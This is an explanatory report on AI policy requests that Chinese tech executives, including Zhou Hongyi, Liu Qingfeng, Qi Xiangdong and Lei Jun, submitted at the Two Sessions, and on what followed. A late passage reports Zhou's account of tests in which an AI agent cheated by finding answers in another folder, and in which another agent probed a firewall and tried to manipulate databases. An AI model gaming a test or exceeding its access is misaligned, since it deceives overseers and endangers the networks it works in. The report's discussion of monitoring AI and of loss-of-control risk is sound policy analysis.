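# Chinese technology executives' AI proposals at the Two Sessions

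## What can a technology executive submit at the Two Sessions, and what happens to it?

China's national legislature and its main political advisory body meet in Beijing for about a week each March, in what are known as the Two Sessions (两会). The legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), has almost 3,000 deputies. The advisory body is the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). Its National Committee began its current five-year term in 2023 with 2,172 members and has no legislative or administrative power, according to The China Project's *Beijing reshuffles advisory body ahead of Two Sessions conclave in March* (2023).

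Members of both bodies keep their ordinary jobs, and some run technology companies. Members can submit written policy requests, and since 2023 many of the technology executives' requests have been about AI. Readers can easily confuse the claim that an executive asked for something with the claims that the government later did something similar and that it did so because the executive asked. Press reports are usually enough to show that an executive made a request. Whether the request caused the government to act depends a good deal on what officials do with requests they receive.

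### Who holds the seats

Lei Jun, founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, is an NPC deputy. So are Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Li Dongsheng, chairman of the electronics maker TCL. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet-security company 360, and Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, are CPPCC members. Laurie Chen's Reuters article *At China political meeting, internet bosses are out, chip execs are in* mistakenly placed Lei in the CPPCC, but Bloomberg's *China NPC Delegate Picks Favor Chip Experts Over Internet Tycoons* and Sixth Tone's *Two Sessions* both list him as an NPC deputy.

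None of them won a public vote. *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People’s Congresses?* (The Diplomat, 2025) explains that citizens elect deputies directly only at the two lowest of China's five levels of people's congress, and each congress then elects the deputies to the one above it. Since 2012, the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that passes most laws between the yearly sessions, has told provincial authorities to nominate and elect people who support the Communist Party's leadership. According to Chen, the Party chooses the members of both bodies that meet at the Two Sessions every five years.

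In 2023 several of the best-known internet founders lost their seats, including Pony Ma of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and William Ding of NetEase. Newcomers included executives of the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong in the NPC and of the AI-chip company Cambricon in the CPPCC. Bloomberg read the change as a sign of Beijing's lingering distrust of private enterprise and its focus on the technology race with the United States. But Yao Jinbo of the classified-ads site 58.com stayed on, and Alibaba and JD.com kept lower-profile people in the CPPCC. Chen counted Lei, Zhou and Liu among the veterans who kept their seats.

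### Bills, suggestions and CPPCC proposals

An NPC deputy can submit a bill or a suggestion, and a CPPCC member can submit a proposal. The best guide to bills is *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) from NPC Observer, a website that the legal researcher Changhao Wei founded and runs. For CPPCC proposals, the CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024) sets out provincial rules that follow the national ones. The 2026 counts in the table come from Wei's *2025 Recording & Review Report* (2026), Cao's *8,406 suggestions from national lawmakers forwarded for review* (2026), and People's Daily (2026).

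| | Bill (议案) | Suggestion (建议) | CPPCC proposal (提案) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit it | At least 30 NPC deputies, or a whole delegation | A single NPC deputy | A CPPCC member, or a party, organisation or committee within the CPPCC |
| Whom it asks to act | The NPC itself | Any Party or state body, usually a central government agency | The body responsible for the matter |
| Who answers | An NPC special committee, in a year-end report | The agency, to the deputy | The agency, in writing |
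| Submitted in March 2026 | 226 | 8,406 | 5,865 |

A suggestion can also ask for a new law, so when a newspaper reports that an executive "called for legislation", the document may well be a suggestion with one signature that will be sent to a ministry. English-language reports make the two harder to tell apart because they use the terms inconsistently. Xinhua's *Top legislature addresses all 271 proposals from NPC deputies* (2024) used "proposals" for bills, and Sixth Tone used "motion", the usual official English for a bill, for something a CPPCC member had submitted.

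### The path of a bill

Screening begins before a proposal is submitted. *May 2025*, an issue of the NPC Observer newsletter (Wei, 2025), reviews the Standing Committee's yearly plans for its work with deputies. Since 2020, the committee has arranged for government agencies and courts to brief deputies on their priorities and recommend topics, and the NPC's 35 delegations vet what their deputies want to submit. Wei tentatively attributes a steep fall in bills to these practices, from an average of 465 a year in 2013–2022 to 269 in 2025. The number fell again to 226 in 2026, the fewest in at least two decades. Suggestions have not fallen in the same way, perhaps because they need only one signature and are harder to police.

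Those briefings make a deputy's influence hard to trace. If a ministry tells deputies what it is working on, and a deputy then asks for exactly that in March, the later policy will match the request even though the request did not influence it.

Once the session opens, a bill goes to the Secretariat, a temporary office that screens submissions for the Presidium. The Presidium presides over the session and controls its agenda. NPC Observer found that in 45 years the Secretariat recommended only one deputies' bill for a vote at the same session, a 1993 request from the Guangdong delegation about preparations for the handover of Hong Kong. Officials fix the agenda in advance, and a former Standing Committee official wrote that new bills could bring in "uncertain and uncontrollable factors". Many bills also aren't ready for a vote. In 2021, only 51.8% contained a draft legal text.

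Each bill goes instead to one of ten special committees, which divide the NPC's work by subject. Over the next four to six months the committee asks the relevant ministries and Party bodies for their opinions and talks to the sponsors. The National People's Congress's committee on supervisory and judicial affairs (2024), reporting on the 37 bills it received in 2023, described contacting deputies by phone, by WeChat and in person, and then going through the bills one by one at a single meeting in September. In October or December the committees report to the Standing Committee. Their verdicts mostly depend on how far along the law already is, and NPC Observer sorts them into five usual outcomes:

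- The legislature has passed the law in the meantime. The committee notes that the drafters studied the bill and used its ideas to some extent.
- A draft is under review. The committee promises to study the bill and "actively" work its ideas in.
- The law is in a legislative plan. The committee asks the drafters to consider the bill and speed up, and usually reports their progress.
- The law is in no plan, but the committee thinks it should be. It recommends adding the law in due course, or asks the responsible department to come forward with a proposal.
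- The committee thinks the law premature or unwise. It points to existing rules, asks for lower-level regulations first, or asks for better enforcement.

The refusals are worded indirectly. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Wei, 2026) describes a bill for a law to promote the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and other low-flying craft. Regulators agreed with it "in principle" but thought the industry too unsettled for a comprehensive statute, and the committee asked them to put forward legislation "at the appropriate time". When another bill proposed a Data Resource Law, the National Data Administration replied that existing policy already covered the subject, and the committee agreed. Deputies' bills for a comprehensive AI Law have received similar replies.

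Official success counts also need care, because deputies often ask for laws that are already planned. In December 2025 Huang Haihua, a spokesman for the legislature, tied 43 deputies' bills to 19 pieces of legislation that the Standing Committee had passed, was reviewing or had scheduled, according to China Daily's *Deputies now more engaged in legislation* (2025). Wei reports that 119 of the 222 bills on legislation in 2026 concerned projects already in the five-year legislative plan.

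### The path of a suggestion or a CPPCC proposal

Executives mostly use the lighter instruments, such as suggestions. Kong Ling, deputy director of the Standing Committee's Deputies Affairs Commission, described how these are processed in *How are deputies' suggestions handled?* (2026). The commission and other authorities sort the suggestions and assign each to an agency; on 26 March 2025 they assigned that year's 9,160 suggestions to 211 bodies. The agency must then consult the deputy and reply within three months, or within six if the matter is complicated or hard to handle. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Deputies* (2025) sets these deadlines and requires the agency to study the suggestion and respond, but not to agree with it.

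The Council of Chairpersons, which leads the Standing Committee, can designate a few suggestions as "key suggestions", and an NPC special committee then supervises how the agencies handle them. In 2023 the Council picked 19 of 8,314 suggestions, Xinhua reported. Under the NPC Standing Committee's plan for work with deputies, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度代表工作计划* (2026), the Standing Committee's Party group and the Council choose the topics of the key suggestions.

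Wu Meifang, a deputy from Anhui, made one of the key suggestions of 2025, on preventing juvenile crime. The national prosecutor's office led the work on it, assisted by four other bodies, including the internet regulator and the education ministry, according to Ni (2026), in *从代表建议“办理”到系统施策“治理*. Prosecutors contacted Wu several times within three months. Ni credits deputies' suggestions with an important part in a fall in juvenile prosecutions during 2025, which is a strong claim given that Wu's suggestion reached prosecutors only that spring. Wu makes a more modest claim in Xie (2026), *全国人大代表建议办理,“金点子”何以“落地有声”?*, saying that all 34 of the deputy's submissions in just over eight years received replies and that agencies carried out some of them.

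CPPCC proposals go through their own screening. Of the 5,865 that arrived in March 2026, the CPPCC registered 5,005, merged 451 with others and downgraded 409 to "opinions and suggestions", People's Daily reported. Registered proposals go to an agency for a written reply. The CPPCC put its handling rate for 2025 at 99.9%, CGTN reported in *CPPCC handled 99.9% of 5,061 registered proposals in 2025* (2026). This rate is good evidence that agencies process the proposals they receive, but it doesn't show what they decide.

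Agencies under the State Council, China's central government, handled 8,754 suggestions from NPC deputies and 4,868 CPPCC proposals in 2025. They "adopted" more than 4,900 of the ideas in them and introduced over 2,200 related policy measures, according to CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals in 2025* (2026). The number of adopted ideas equals a little over a third of the number of submissions (13,622), and the share for 2023 was similar.

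The government did not define "adopted". People's Daily (2024) reported for 2023 that agencies issued over 2,000 measures "based on" some 4,700 suggestions and proposals, so an adopted submission is probably one that an agency has linked to a measure. The agency makes that link itself, and several submissions can share a measure. The count does not show whether the agency used all of a request or only one sentence, or whether it had drafted the measure before the request came in.

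### Evidence of influence

In the past four decades the NPC has never acted directly on a legislative bill from its deputies. Xing Binwen, now a law professor at Jilin University, reviewed all the special committees' reports from 1983 to 2015, which cover 10,072 bills, to see whether the bills mattered in other ways. According to NPC Observer's summary of the 2017 study, Xing found four indirect ways the bills had an effect.

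Bills can put a law on the agenda. Xing traces the 1993 consumer-protection law to deputies' bills from earlier years, and NPC Observer reports that a 2021 bill on protecting black soil prompted a special committee to draft a law that same year. These cases are the best evidence of influence, because deputies requested the laws before there was a plan to draft them. Bills can also keep a planned law moving, because the drafters have to report their progress publicly every year that deputies ask again.

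Third, bills can shape the content of laws that the government drafts. Xing could not measure this well because the bills are not public. The clearest case is a 2007 amendment to the Civil Procedure Law, which was based mainly on one bill from deputies, but its lead sponsor was already an insider, the president of a provincial high court. Lastly, bills can push officials to enforce existing law better or to admit that it has gaps. Deputies asked for a household registration law for years. In 2002 a committee conceded that the 1950s rules no longer met practical needs, but the law did not become a formal project in a five-year plan until 2023.

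Xing's material is biased, because the committees that wrote the reports had reason to show deputies being heard. It also ends before the vetting of the 2020s. *The Completed Construction of the Xi Jinping System of Governance*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more sceptical about the present and says the days of deputies' policy entrepreneurship "seem long gone". The Diplomat cites empirical research in which deputies do press their constituents' interests, but within strictly policed bounds and on everyday matters such as education and healthcare. Both accounts can be true of AI, since complaining about online fraud is much safer than complaining about censorship.

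### What a seat is worth to a company

An executive may want a seat for reasons that have little to do with changing policy. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, found that over 500 NPC deputies were company chief executives, and tested whether their companies benefited during the 2008–2012 term. Because companies with a deputy may well have been stronger to begin with, Truex weighted the comparison companies so that, as a group, they matched the deputies' companies on financial measures from before the term, a technique called entropy balancing. A seat added 1.5 percentage points to a company's returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin in a given year.

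Truex attributed most of the gain to reputation and less to formal influence on policy. The weighting can only balance companies on what their accounts record, so if the Party gives seats to people whose companies it already means to favour, some of the benefit of that favour will be wrongly attributed to the seat. Still, if most of the gain comes from reputation, a well-publicised request to the government could benefit an executive's company even when the ministry does nothing about it. The Deputies Law forbids deputies to use their position for "disguised commercial activities for personal gain", but this does not obviously cover asking for a policy that would help a deputy's whole industry.

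Yue Hou, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, found a different benefit of holding a seat in a local legislature. For *The Private Sector in Public Office* (2019), Hou ran two national audit experiments, in which researchers send officials near-identical requests that differ in one detail about the sender, then compare the responses. Officials were much more likely to respond to entrepreneurs with connections to a local legislature, while Party membership made no difference. In *Protection from Predation* (2019), Hou used a national survey of entrepreneurs to test whether a seat protects its holder from expropriation, and likened the cost of winning one to an insurance premium. According to the Center for the Study of Contemporary China's summary of a talk by Hou, 51% of entrepreneurs reported having faced expropriation. It is hard to say how much of this applies to the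 head of a company like Xiaomi, who has a national seat and far better connections.

### What outsiders can read

The Standing Committee publishes each bill's title, lead sponsor and number of sponsors, then a short summary at the end of the year. Outsiders usually get less information about suggestions and CPPCC proposals. In *Two Sessions on AI*, a survey of the 2024 AI requests, Yu notes that the texts are not public and relies on Chinese media coverage, as nearly everyone writing about the subject must.

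Much of that coverage is based on interviews with the executives and on company releases. The executives choose which requests to publicise and how to describe them, and readers usually cannot check the description against the document. Lei Jun, who published the text of a 2025 suggestion, is an exception. Small details can be unreliable even in well-documented cases. Officials cited the handling of Wu Meifang's suggestion on juvenile crime as a model, yet Xie and Ni give the suggestion two different titles.

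## What did AI and cybersecurity executives propose?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. At the next Two Sessions, in March 2023, executives who had usually asked for help with cybersecurity or small businesses also asked for help with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. From 2023 to 2026, Zhou Hongyi, Liu Qingfeng and Qi Xiangdong asked mostly for computing power, data, money and customers for Chinese AI. Zhou's and Qi's companies sell protection against AI's risks, and the three executives asked for that too.

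### Zhou Hongyi (360)

Peng (2023) reports in *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新* that Zhou made two AI requests in 2023. Zhou asked for a large technology company to team up with a leading research institution, as Microsoft had with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Zhou argued that OpenAI had concentrated on research while Microsoft supplied engineering and product sense, and that Chinese laboratories needed the same help to turn research into products people would use. Zhou also asked the state to back several long-term open-source projects for large models.

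In 2024 Zhou asked for specialised models, each built for one industry or task. Yu reports that Zhou wanted government bodies and state-owned companies to be the first to open up their work to such models. Zhou explained the proposal to Ren and Yang (2024) that November in *360集团创始人周鸿祎:把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, saying that China faced limits on AI chips and data, so it should use its strengths and leave others to compete over ever-larger models.

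In a separate 2024 proposal on the security of large models, Zhou divided the risks into technical security (networks, data and the model's output), content security (people misusing the model) and human security (whether people can keep very capable AI under control). Yu presents the last as a warning of an existential threat to humanity, a stronger claim than the proposal summary Yu quotes. Zhou wanted China to draft security standards for large models and evaluate models for security, according to China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024). Zhou also wanted developers to build security in from the start.

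By March 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released world-class models that used relatively little computing power. Zhou wanted more companies to repeat that success, and asked regulators to tolerate some hallucination, or false content that a model presents as fact. Zhou also expected government bodies and companies to connect models to their internal documents and to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A model with access to confidential files may reveal them to anyone who asks, and an attacker who takes over an agent could stop a production line.

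In an interview with Ma, Fan and colleagues (2025) in *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势*, Zhou proposed "using models to police models" (以模制模), with security models monitoring the main model, its documents and its agents. He also proposed that companies with a complete "security + AI" offering receive policy support and lead an industry alliance to test and promote security products.

In 2026 Zhou turned to inference, the computing needed to run a trained model. Zhou asked for a nationally coordinated network of inference centres near industrial areas and for Chinese chips designed for inference, according to Lv and Zhu's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power*. Zhou expected billions of agents to need them. At the same session, Zhou warned of "hacker agents" and again recommended using AI to defend against them, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in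 the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

### Liu Qingfeng (iFlytek)

Liu's 2023 suggestion was broader. China Electronics News (2023) listed its seven parts, including public computing centres for universities and companies, a national platform to pool the basic data that models need, and support for domestic hardware and software. Liu also wanted research into which jobs AI might replace, and corresponding changes to the rules on re-employment. Liu admitted that Chinese models were still well behind ChatGPT.

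The next year Liu asked for a national plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. China Daily's *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (2024) used it more loosely, for AI versatile enough to write essays, check code and draw up business plans. The plan would build on China's 2017 AI plan and cover computing power, data, evaluation standards, research, talent, law and ethics. Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024) reported nine measures from a document iFlytek sent to the press, including five years of special projects on computing power, data and algorithms. Yu adds that Liu wanted dedicated research on the ethics of AGI.

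Liu was unusual in this. Yu found that most members in 2024 regarded AGI as a distant goal and preferred to discuss applications. Zhou wanted to work around China's shortage of chips, while Liu wanted the state to concentrate its resources on closing the gap in general models. Liu thought iFlytek's Spark model could match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, within six months, but he thought the gap might grow to more than a year once GPT-5 appeared.

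Liu's 2025 requests were more commercial. Liu asked the government to give special funding to companies that make Chinese AI chips or train models on them, and to encourage state-owned companies to give priority to models built on those chips when buying, China Daily reported. Liu also asked for AI skills in the school curriculum and changes to the university entrance exam, according to Science and Technology Daily (2025). To address AI hallucination, Liu proposed a trusted store of information.

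### Qi Xiangdong (Qi-Anxin), and requests on chips and data

ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, a round-up of the 2023 session, includes Qi's warning that ChatGPT could turn people who cannot code into hackers. Qi seems to have said this in an interview rather than in a proposal. A newspaper interview with Qi, printed on the same page as Peng's interview with Zhou, lists the titles of Qi's five proposals that year. Three are about private companies, two are about cybersecurity in general, and none mentions AI.

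In a 2024 proposal, Qi argued that AI would worsen cyberattacks and military threats, and asked the government to support "AI + security" products much as it had supported electric cars, with special funds, cheap loans and research grants. According to China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025), Qi's 2025 proposals covered AI security and the software industry, and Qi was mainly worried about data breaches and fraud. By 2026 Qi was warning that AI with "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions could escape human control.

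Qi's preferred defence changed too. In 2023 Qi thought people working with machines would do better than "defeating AI with AI", because security is ultimately a contest between human attackers and human defenders. Three years later Qi told China Electronics News (2026) that using AI against AI was one of three keys to balancing innovation with security, which brought Qi close to Zhou's position.

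In 2024, Cao Peng, chair of the technology committee at the online retailer JD.com, asked the government to encourage the use of Chinese-made AI chips, arguing that chips improve fastest when companies use them. The same year, Zhou Yuan, founder of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, asked for common labelling standards, a data-trading system and more open government data to relieve a shortage of good Chinese training text.

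### Leniency or labels for hallucination

Zhou and Liu both raised hallucination in 2025 but wanted quite different things from the government. Zhou argued that developers cannot remove it, because it comes from the same ability to connect distant ideas that makes models creative. In Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025), Zhou said this ability might help scientists imagine new drug molecules or protein structures. Zhou therefore wanted regulators to let companies correct ordinary mistakes rather than immediately shut a service down or remove it from sale. Zhou based this proposal on the "safe harbour" rule of internet law, under which a platform generally escapes liability for what its users post if it removes unlawful material once someone reports it.

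Liu asked for a "safe, trustworthy, and dynamically updated" store of sources labeled by credibility, according to Shine's *The slippery slope*. Liu also wanted regulators and technology platforms to develop systems for managing hallucination.

Zhou had support on the technical point. At a forum that Global Times held in June 2025, Shi Lin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute backed by the industry ministry, said that developers can reduce hallucination in current models but cannot eliminate it. But this doesn't settle who should bear the losses from these errors. The safe-harbour comparison is also imperfect, because that rule protects a company from liability for what other people post, while a hallucination comes from the company's own product.

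Zhou limited the request to ordinary mistakes and conceded that hallucination is a very serious problem in medicine, law and finance. Zhu Xufeng of Tsinghua University similarly said at the forum that a false claim does little damage in casual conversation but can do a great deal in a court ruling or a diagnosis. A lenient policy would need a workable way to separate ordinary mistakes from serious ones.

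Liu's idea also had support at the forum, where Wu Shenkuo of Beijing Normal University proposed a trusted source base in almost the same words. Such a base could work through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Zhou recommends retrieval too, so a government could build Liu's library and still be lenient with companies whose models make mistakes. Deciding who awards the credibility labels is a harder problem. In a country with extensive censorship, that body could easily give low ratings to sources that are accurate but unwelcome.

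### Would the requests benefit the executives' own companies?

In 2024, Zhou suggested, "perhaps self-servingly" in Yu's words, that the government and state-owned companies work with firms that have "AI + security" capabilities. Many of the other requests may also have been self-serving. The table lists some of them alongside what each company sells or was developing. The entry on 360's search engine and browser comes from BestHub's *Taming LLM Hallucinations*.

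| Request | The company's business |
|---|---|
| Zhou: support for "security + AI" companies (2025) | 360 sells cybersecurity services and develops security models |
| Zhou: tolerance for hallucination (2025) | 360 offers an AI search engine and an AI browser |
| Liu: state purchasing of models built on Chinese chips (2025) | iFlytek's Spark model runs on Chinese computing power |
| Liu: AI skills in the school curriculum (2025) | iFlytek sells educational software |
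| Qi: subsidies for "AI + security" products (2024) | Qi-Anxin was already training its own security model in 2023 |
| Qi: dedicated protection for robots (2026) | Qi-Anxin tests robots' security and has developed defences for them |

Liu's purchasing request suits iFlytek particularly well. He described Spark as the first Chinese large language model trained entirely on domestic computing power, so a preference for such models would put rivals that had used imported chips at a disadvantage. In 2023, Zhou asked local governments to write city cybersecurity centres into their development plans, and he was fairly open about the commercial side. 360 was already running a version of these centres, and Zhou told Peng that building them would enlarge the market.

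Some requests are much harder to explain by self-interest. Research into job losses or the ethics of AGI, for example, would not obviously have helped iFlytek sell a product.

The executives can also reply that they see the risks before most people do. Qi-Anxin detected many attacks on DeepSeek in early 2025. In an October 2026 interview, TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI*, Zhou said that 360 had caught about 60 hacking groups with foreign state backing. He also described internal tests in which an AI agent cheated when it found the answers in another folder. OpenClaw, an agent that can install software and write its own tools, behaved worse. Zhou said it probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases inside a company network. He concluded that AI will certainly slip out of control at times, and that how much harm it will do is unclear.

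This evidence comes from companies that profit when people are alarmed, and the same interview promotes a 360 system credited with finding more than 10,000 software flaws in three months. Even so, the experience makes the warnings more credible, though it lends less support to the proposed remedies. An agent that cheats in tests is a good reason to have agents evaluated, preferably by someone with no commercial interest, but a weaker reason to subsidise 360.

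In the interview, Zhou similarly suspects American AI companies of publicising their models' dangers partly to win rules that would hold back latecomers, though Zhou accepts that the dangers are real. Zhou's own warnings also seem to be partly self-interested but based on real dangers.

### How the requests line up with government policy

Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ Initiative, the government's programme to spread AI through the economy, at the same 2024 session where Zhou requested industry models, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024). Officials had prepared Li's work report before any ministry could have handled that year's submissions, so the initiative was not a response to Zhou's request. Within hours of the announcement, Liu told reporters after the opening meeting on 5 March that the country should carry out "AI+", according to China Trade News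 (2024). The wording, at least, probably passed from the government to the executive. Liu had asked for large-scale use of models across industries in 2023, early enough to have influenced the initiative, but many other people wanted that too.

Later work reports covered AI in more detail. AI Safety in China found that the 2024 report mentioned AI innovation and AI+ only briefly, while the 2025 report referred to large models, AI-enabled phones and robotics. In 2026 Li called for faster adoption of AI agents, promised support for open-source communities and, for the first time in a work report, called for "improving AI governance". Zhou had requested similar support for open source three years earlier, but by 2026 Li could say that Chinese models led the world in open source, which gave the government its own reason to support them.

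The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, published at the 2026 session, mentions "exploring pathways towards AGI development". This falls far short of the separate national plan that Liu wanted, and AI Safety in China notes that the Chinese term (通用人工智能) can also mean simply "general AI". Zhu Song-Chun, a computer scientist and CPPCC member, had proposed an AGI effort before Liu, in March 2023, on the scale of China's early nuclear and satellite programmes. A meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, also briefly mentioned general AI that year. The Plan also promises to develop general and industry-specific models in parallel, so both Liu and Zhou could claim partial success.

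The Plan includes risk management over the full lifecycle of AI, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China traces this language to Xi Jinping's remarks at a Politburo study session on AI, which Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025) dates to 25 April 2025. Zhou had called for security at every stage of AI's use the month before, so the timing makes his influence possible. The simpler explanation is that officials drafting a Five-Year Plan follow Xi's wording. Qi called for security across the "full lifecycle" of AI applications in March 2026, nearly a year after Xi's remarks.

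The Plan lists three risks: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It does not list loss of control, the most serious danger that Zhou and Qi raised, although the industry minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters at the 2026 session that AI must remain under people's control.

The Plan comes closer to meeting one of Liu's less noticed requests, which was for research on AI's effect on jobs. Three years after that request, the Plan provides for monitoring the effect and retraining workers. Any government would probably have worried about this by 2026, even without Liu's request.

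The ministries' replies could help settle some of these questions, but no reply to these executives' AI requests appears to be public. The closest thing to a reply is Qi's comment to China Daily in 2025 that some suggestions had received "positive feedback" from government departments. Qi did not say which suggestions, or whether the departments had acted on them.

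## What did Lei Jun propose on deepfakes and self-driving cars, and what followed?

On 4 March 2025, Xiaomi published five suggestions that its founder, Lei Jun, was taking to that year's NPC session. Laoyaoba (2025) reproduces the full Chinese text, which can be compared clause by clause with later rules.

Two of Lei's five suggestions dealt with deepfakes and self-driving cars, both of which the government went on to regulate. The other three were closer to Xiaomi's products. Lei wanted common standards for chargers and in-car devices, and a rethink of the green licence plates on electric cars, which clash with colourful paint. For AI devices such as phones, wearables and robots, he asked for a basic set of standards by 2027, subsidies for buyers, and a role for leading device makers, including Xiaomi, in planning major projects.

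Lei also made AI proposals in other years. In 2024 he asked for more AI teaching in schools. In 2026 he wanted humanoid robots, which he called "apprentices", to run for 10,000 hours between failures in certain factory jobs by 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Lei Jun's Five Proposals* (2026).

### Lei's case for a deepfake law

Lei had a personal reason to raise deepfakes. "I am one of the primary victims myself," he said in an interview for TMTPOST's *Xiaomi CEO Calls for Legislation to Tackle AI Face-Swapping and Voice-Cloning Issues* (2025). In his suggestion, Lei does not mention this. He argues that "AI face-swapping and voice-imitation" (AI换脸拟声) is hard to police because source material is easy to find, the tools need little skill and the culprits can hide.

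China already had rules on generative AI and on "deep synthesis", the official term for using AI to make or alter media. Lei thought these rules were scattered and too general, left the responsible agencies with overlapping or unclear powers, and ranked low in legal force. Because agencies wrote them, the rules rank below laws passed by the NPC or its Standing Committee and cannot create new crimes. Lei argued that victims therefore have to fall back on scattered provisions about privacy, reputation and the right to one's own image.

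Lei's first remedy was a single-issue law (单行法) on a representative problem such as deepfakes. Xu (2025), in *Xiaomi's CEO Suggests More Innovation, Better Regulation of AI, Self-Driving Cars*, translates the term as "unilateral law", which makes the request hard to understand. The law would set red lines for the use of deepfakes, improve the rules of evidence in infringement cases and increase penalties for crimes committed with AI. Lei did not say where the red lines should go or what a victim should have to prove.

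Lei also wanted platforms to do more. Much of the detail in this part of his proposal is about helping them, although its heading is about enforcing their responsibilities. The government would support companies that develop deepfake-detection technology, and encourage industry codes and awards for well-run platforms. Lei was firmer about messaging apps and content platforms, which he thought should spend more on reviewing content, handling complaints and responding to emergencies. He also counted banks and telecoms operators among the responsible parties, but gave them no particular task.

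Lei's last proposal was public education. He worried most about teenagers, who are curious about new technology, and older people with weak digital skills. He suggested teaching AI ethics in schools, running sessions for the elderly and using short-video platforms to show people how to spot deepfakes.

Lei's own title calls his text a suggestion (建议), although Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025) calls it a "motion", which makes it sound like a bill. As a suggestion, his call for a new law would normally go to officials who could help draft one but could not pass it.

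### The requests from TCL and Midea

TCL chairman Li Dongsheng made a narrower proposal for China to quickly introduce labelling rules for AI-generated content, with clearer penalties for AI providers that break them (Wang, 2025, *TCL, Midea Executives Propose Stricter AI Rules to Combat Deepfakes*). In Science and Technology Daily, Li said that users who post AI-made video or audio should also have a duty to label it.

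Zhong Zheng, chief financial officer of the appliance maker Midea and also an NPC deputy, was concerned about fake experts and celebrities advertising products online. She asked for stricter audits of AI-generated videos and mandatory warning labels, Wang reported.

The concern extended beyond companies. Enzat Tohti, a CPPCC member from Xinjiang, also called for quick legislation and more accountability for platforms, according to Global Times. The article cites AI-generated pictures of a "buried boy" that spread online after an earthquake in Tibet that January.

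### The labelling rules

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The government publishes rules on deep synthesis |
| 2023 | It publishes interim measures on generative AI |
| September 2024 | Regulators release draft labelling measures for comment |
| 28 February 2025 | The government issues a mandatory technical standard for labels |
| 4 March 2025 | The press reports the requests from Lei, Li and Zhong |
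| 7 March 2025 | Date of the final labelling measures |
| 14 March 2025 | Four agencies publish the measures |
| 1 September 2025 | The measures and the standard take effect |
| 29 July 2026 | The internet regulator publishes a draft cyberbullying law |

According to SESEC (2025), the 2022 rules, the 2023 measures and the Cybersecurity Law already emphasised labelling. Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (2025) dates the labelling draft to September 2024, and Lei noted in his suggestion that its public consultation had finished. The technical standard came out four days before Lei published his text. The China Internet Information Office then issued the final measures in its *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025).

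The measures require two kinds of label. Explicit labels are visible or audible, such as a notice on a video's opening screen. Implicit labels are stored in the file's metadata and include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) has the full text in English.

Platforms must check the metadata of what users post. If they find an implicit label, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no implicit label but the user says AI made the content, they must tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If they detect signs of AI themselves, they must label it as suspected AI-generated content. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

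As an exception, a provider can supply content without an explicit label if the user asks for this and the service agreement makes the user's labelling duties and responsibility clear. The provider must then keep the logs for at least six months.

Companies including DeepSeek and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools to comply with the labelling rules, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). A fraudster who makes a fake with private software can still leave the labels out. The platform then has to recognise the fake by other signs, which the better detection technology Lei requested would help it do.

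### Which deepfake requests did the government meet?

Li got most of what he wanted within ten days. The measures require AI providers to label their output and users to declare it when they post it. But Li's request cannot have led to the measures, because NPC officials did not assign that year's suggestions to agencies until 26 March, twelve days after the measures came out. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (2025) notes that the measures implement labelling requirements from earlier regulations.

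Li's request for clearer penalties was less successful, because Article 13 of the measures sets no new fines and leaves violations to existing laws and rules. Zhong, too, got the warning labels she wanted, and the checks that platforms must make partly meet her request for stricter audits.

The measures added to platforms' duties but did not address Lei's complaint about the low legal rank of existing rules, because agencies issued them too. In a statement reposted by zgm.cn (2025), the internet regulator used language close to Lei's, saying the measures responded to wide public calls to speed up special legislation, strengthen technical supervision and make platforms take responsibility. Lei had asked for all of these in some form. But the statement does not mention him, the draft was six months old by then, and phrases such as "压实平台责任" (enforce platforms' responsibility) are common in Chinese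 policy writing.

The draft cyberbullying law of July 2026 comes closer to a single-issue law. According to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026), platforms would have to trace and report the risk of bullying content made or spread with AI, and remove such content. Companies that break the rules could be fined up to 10 million yuan or lose their licences, and schools would have to teach about cyberbullying. The regulator took comments until 28 August.

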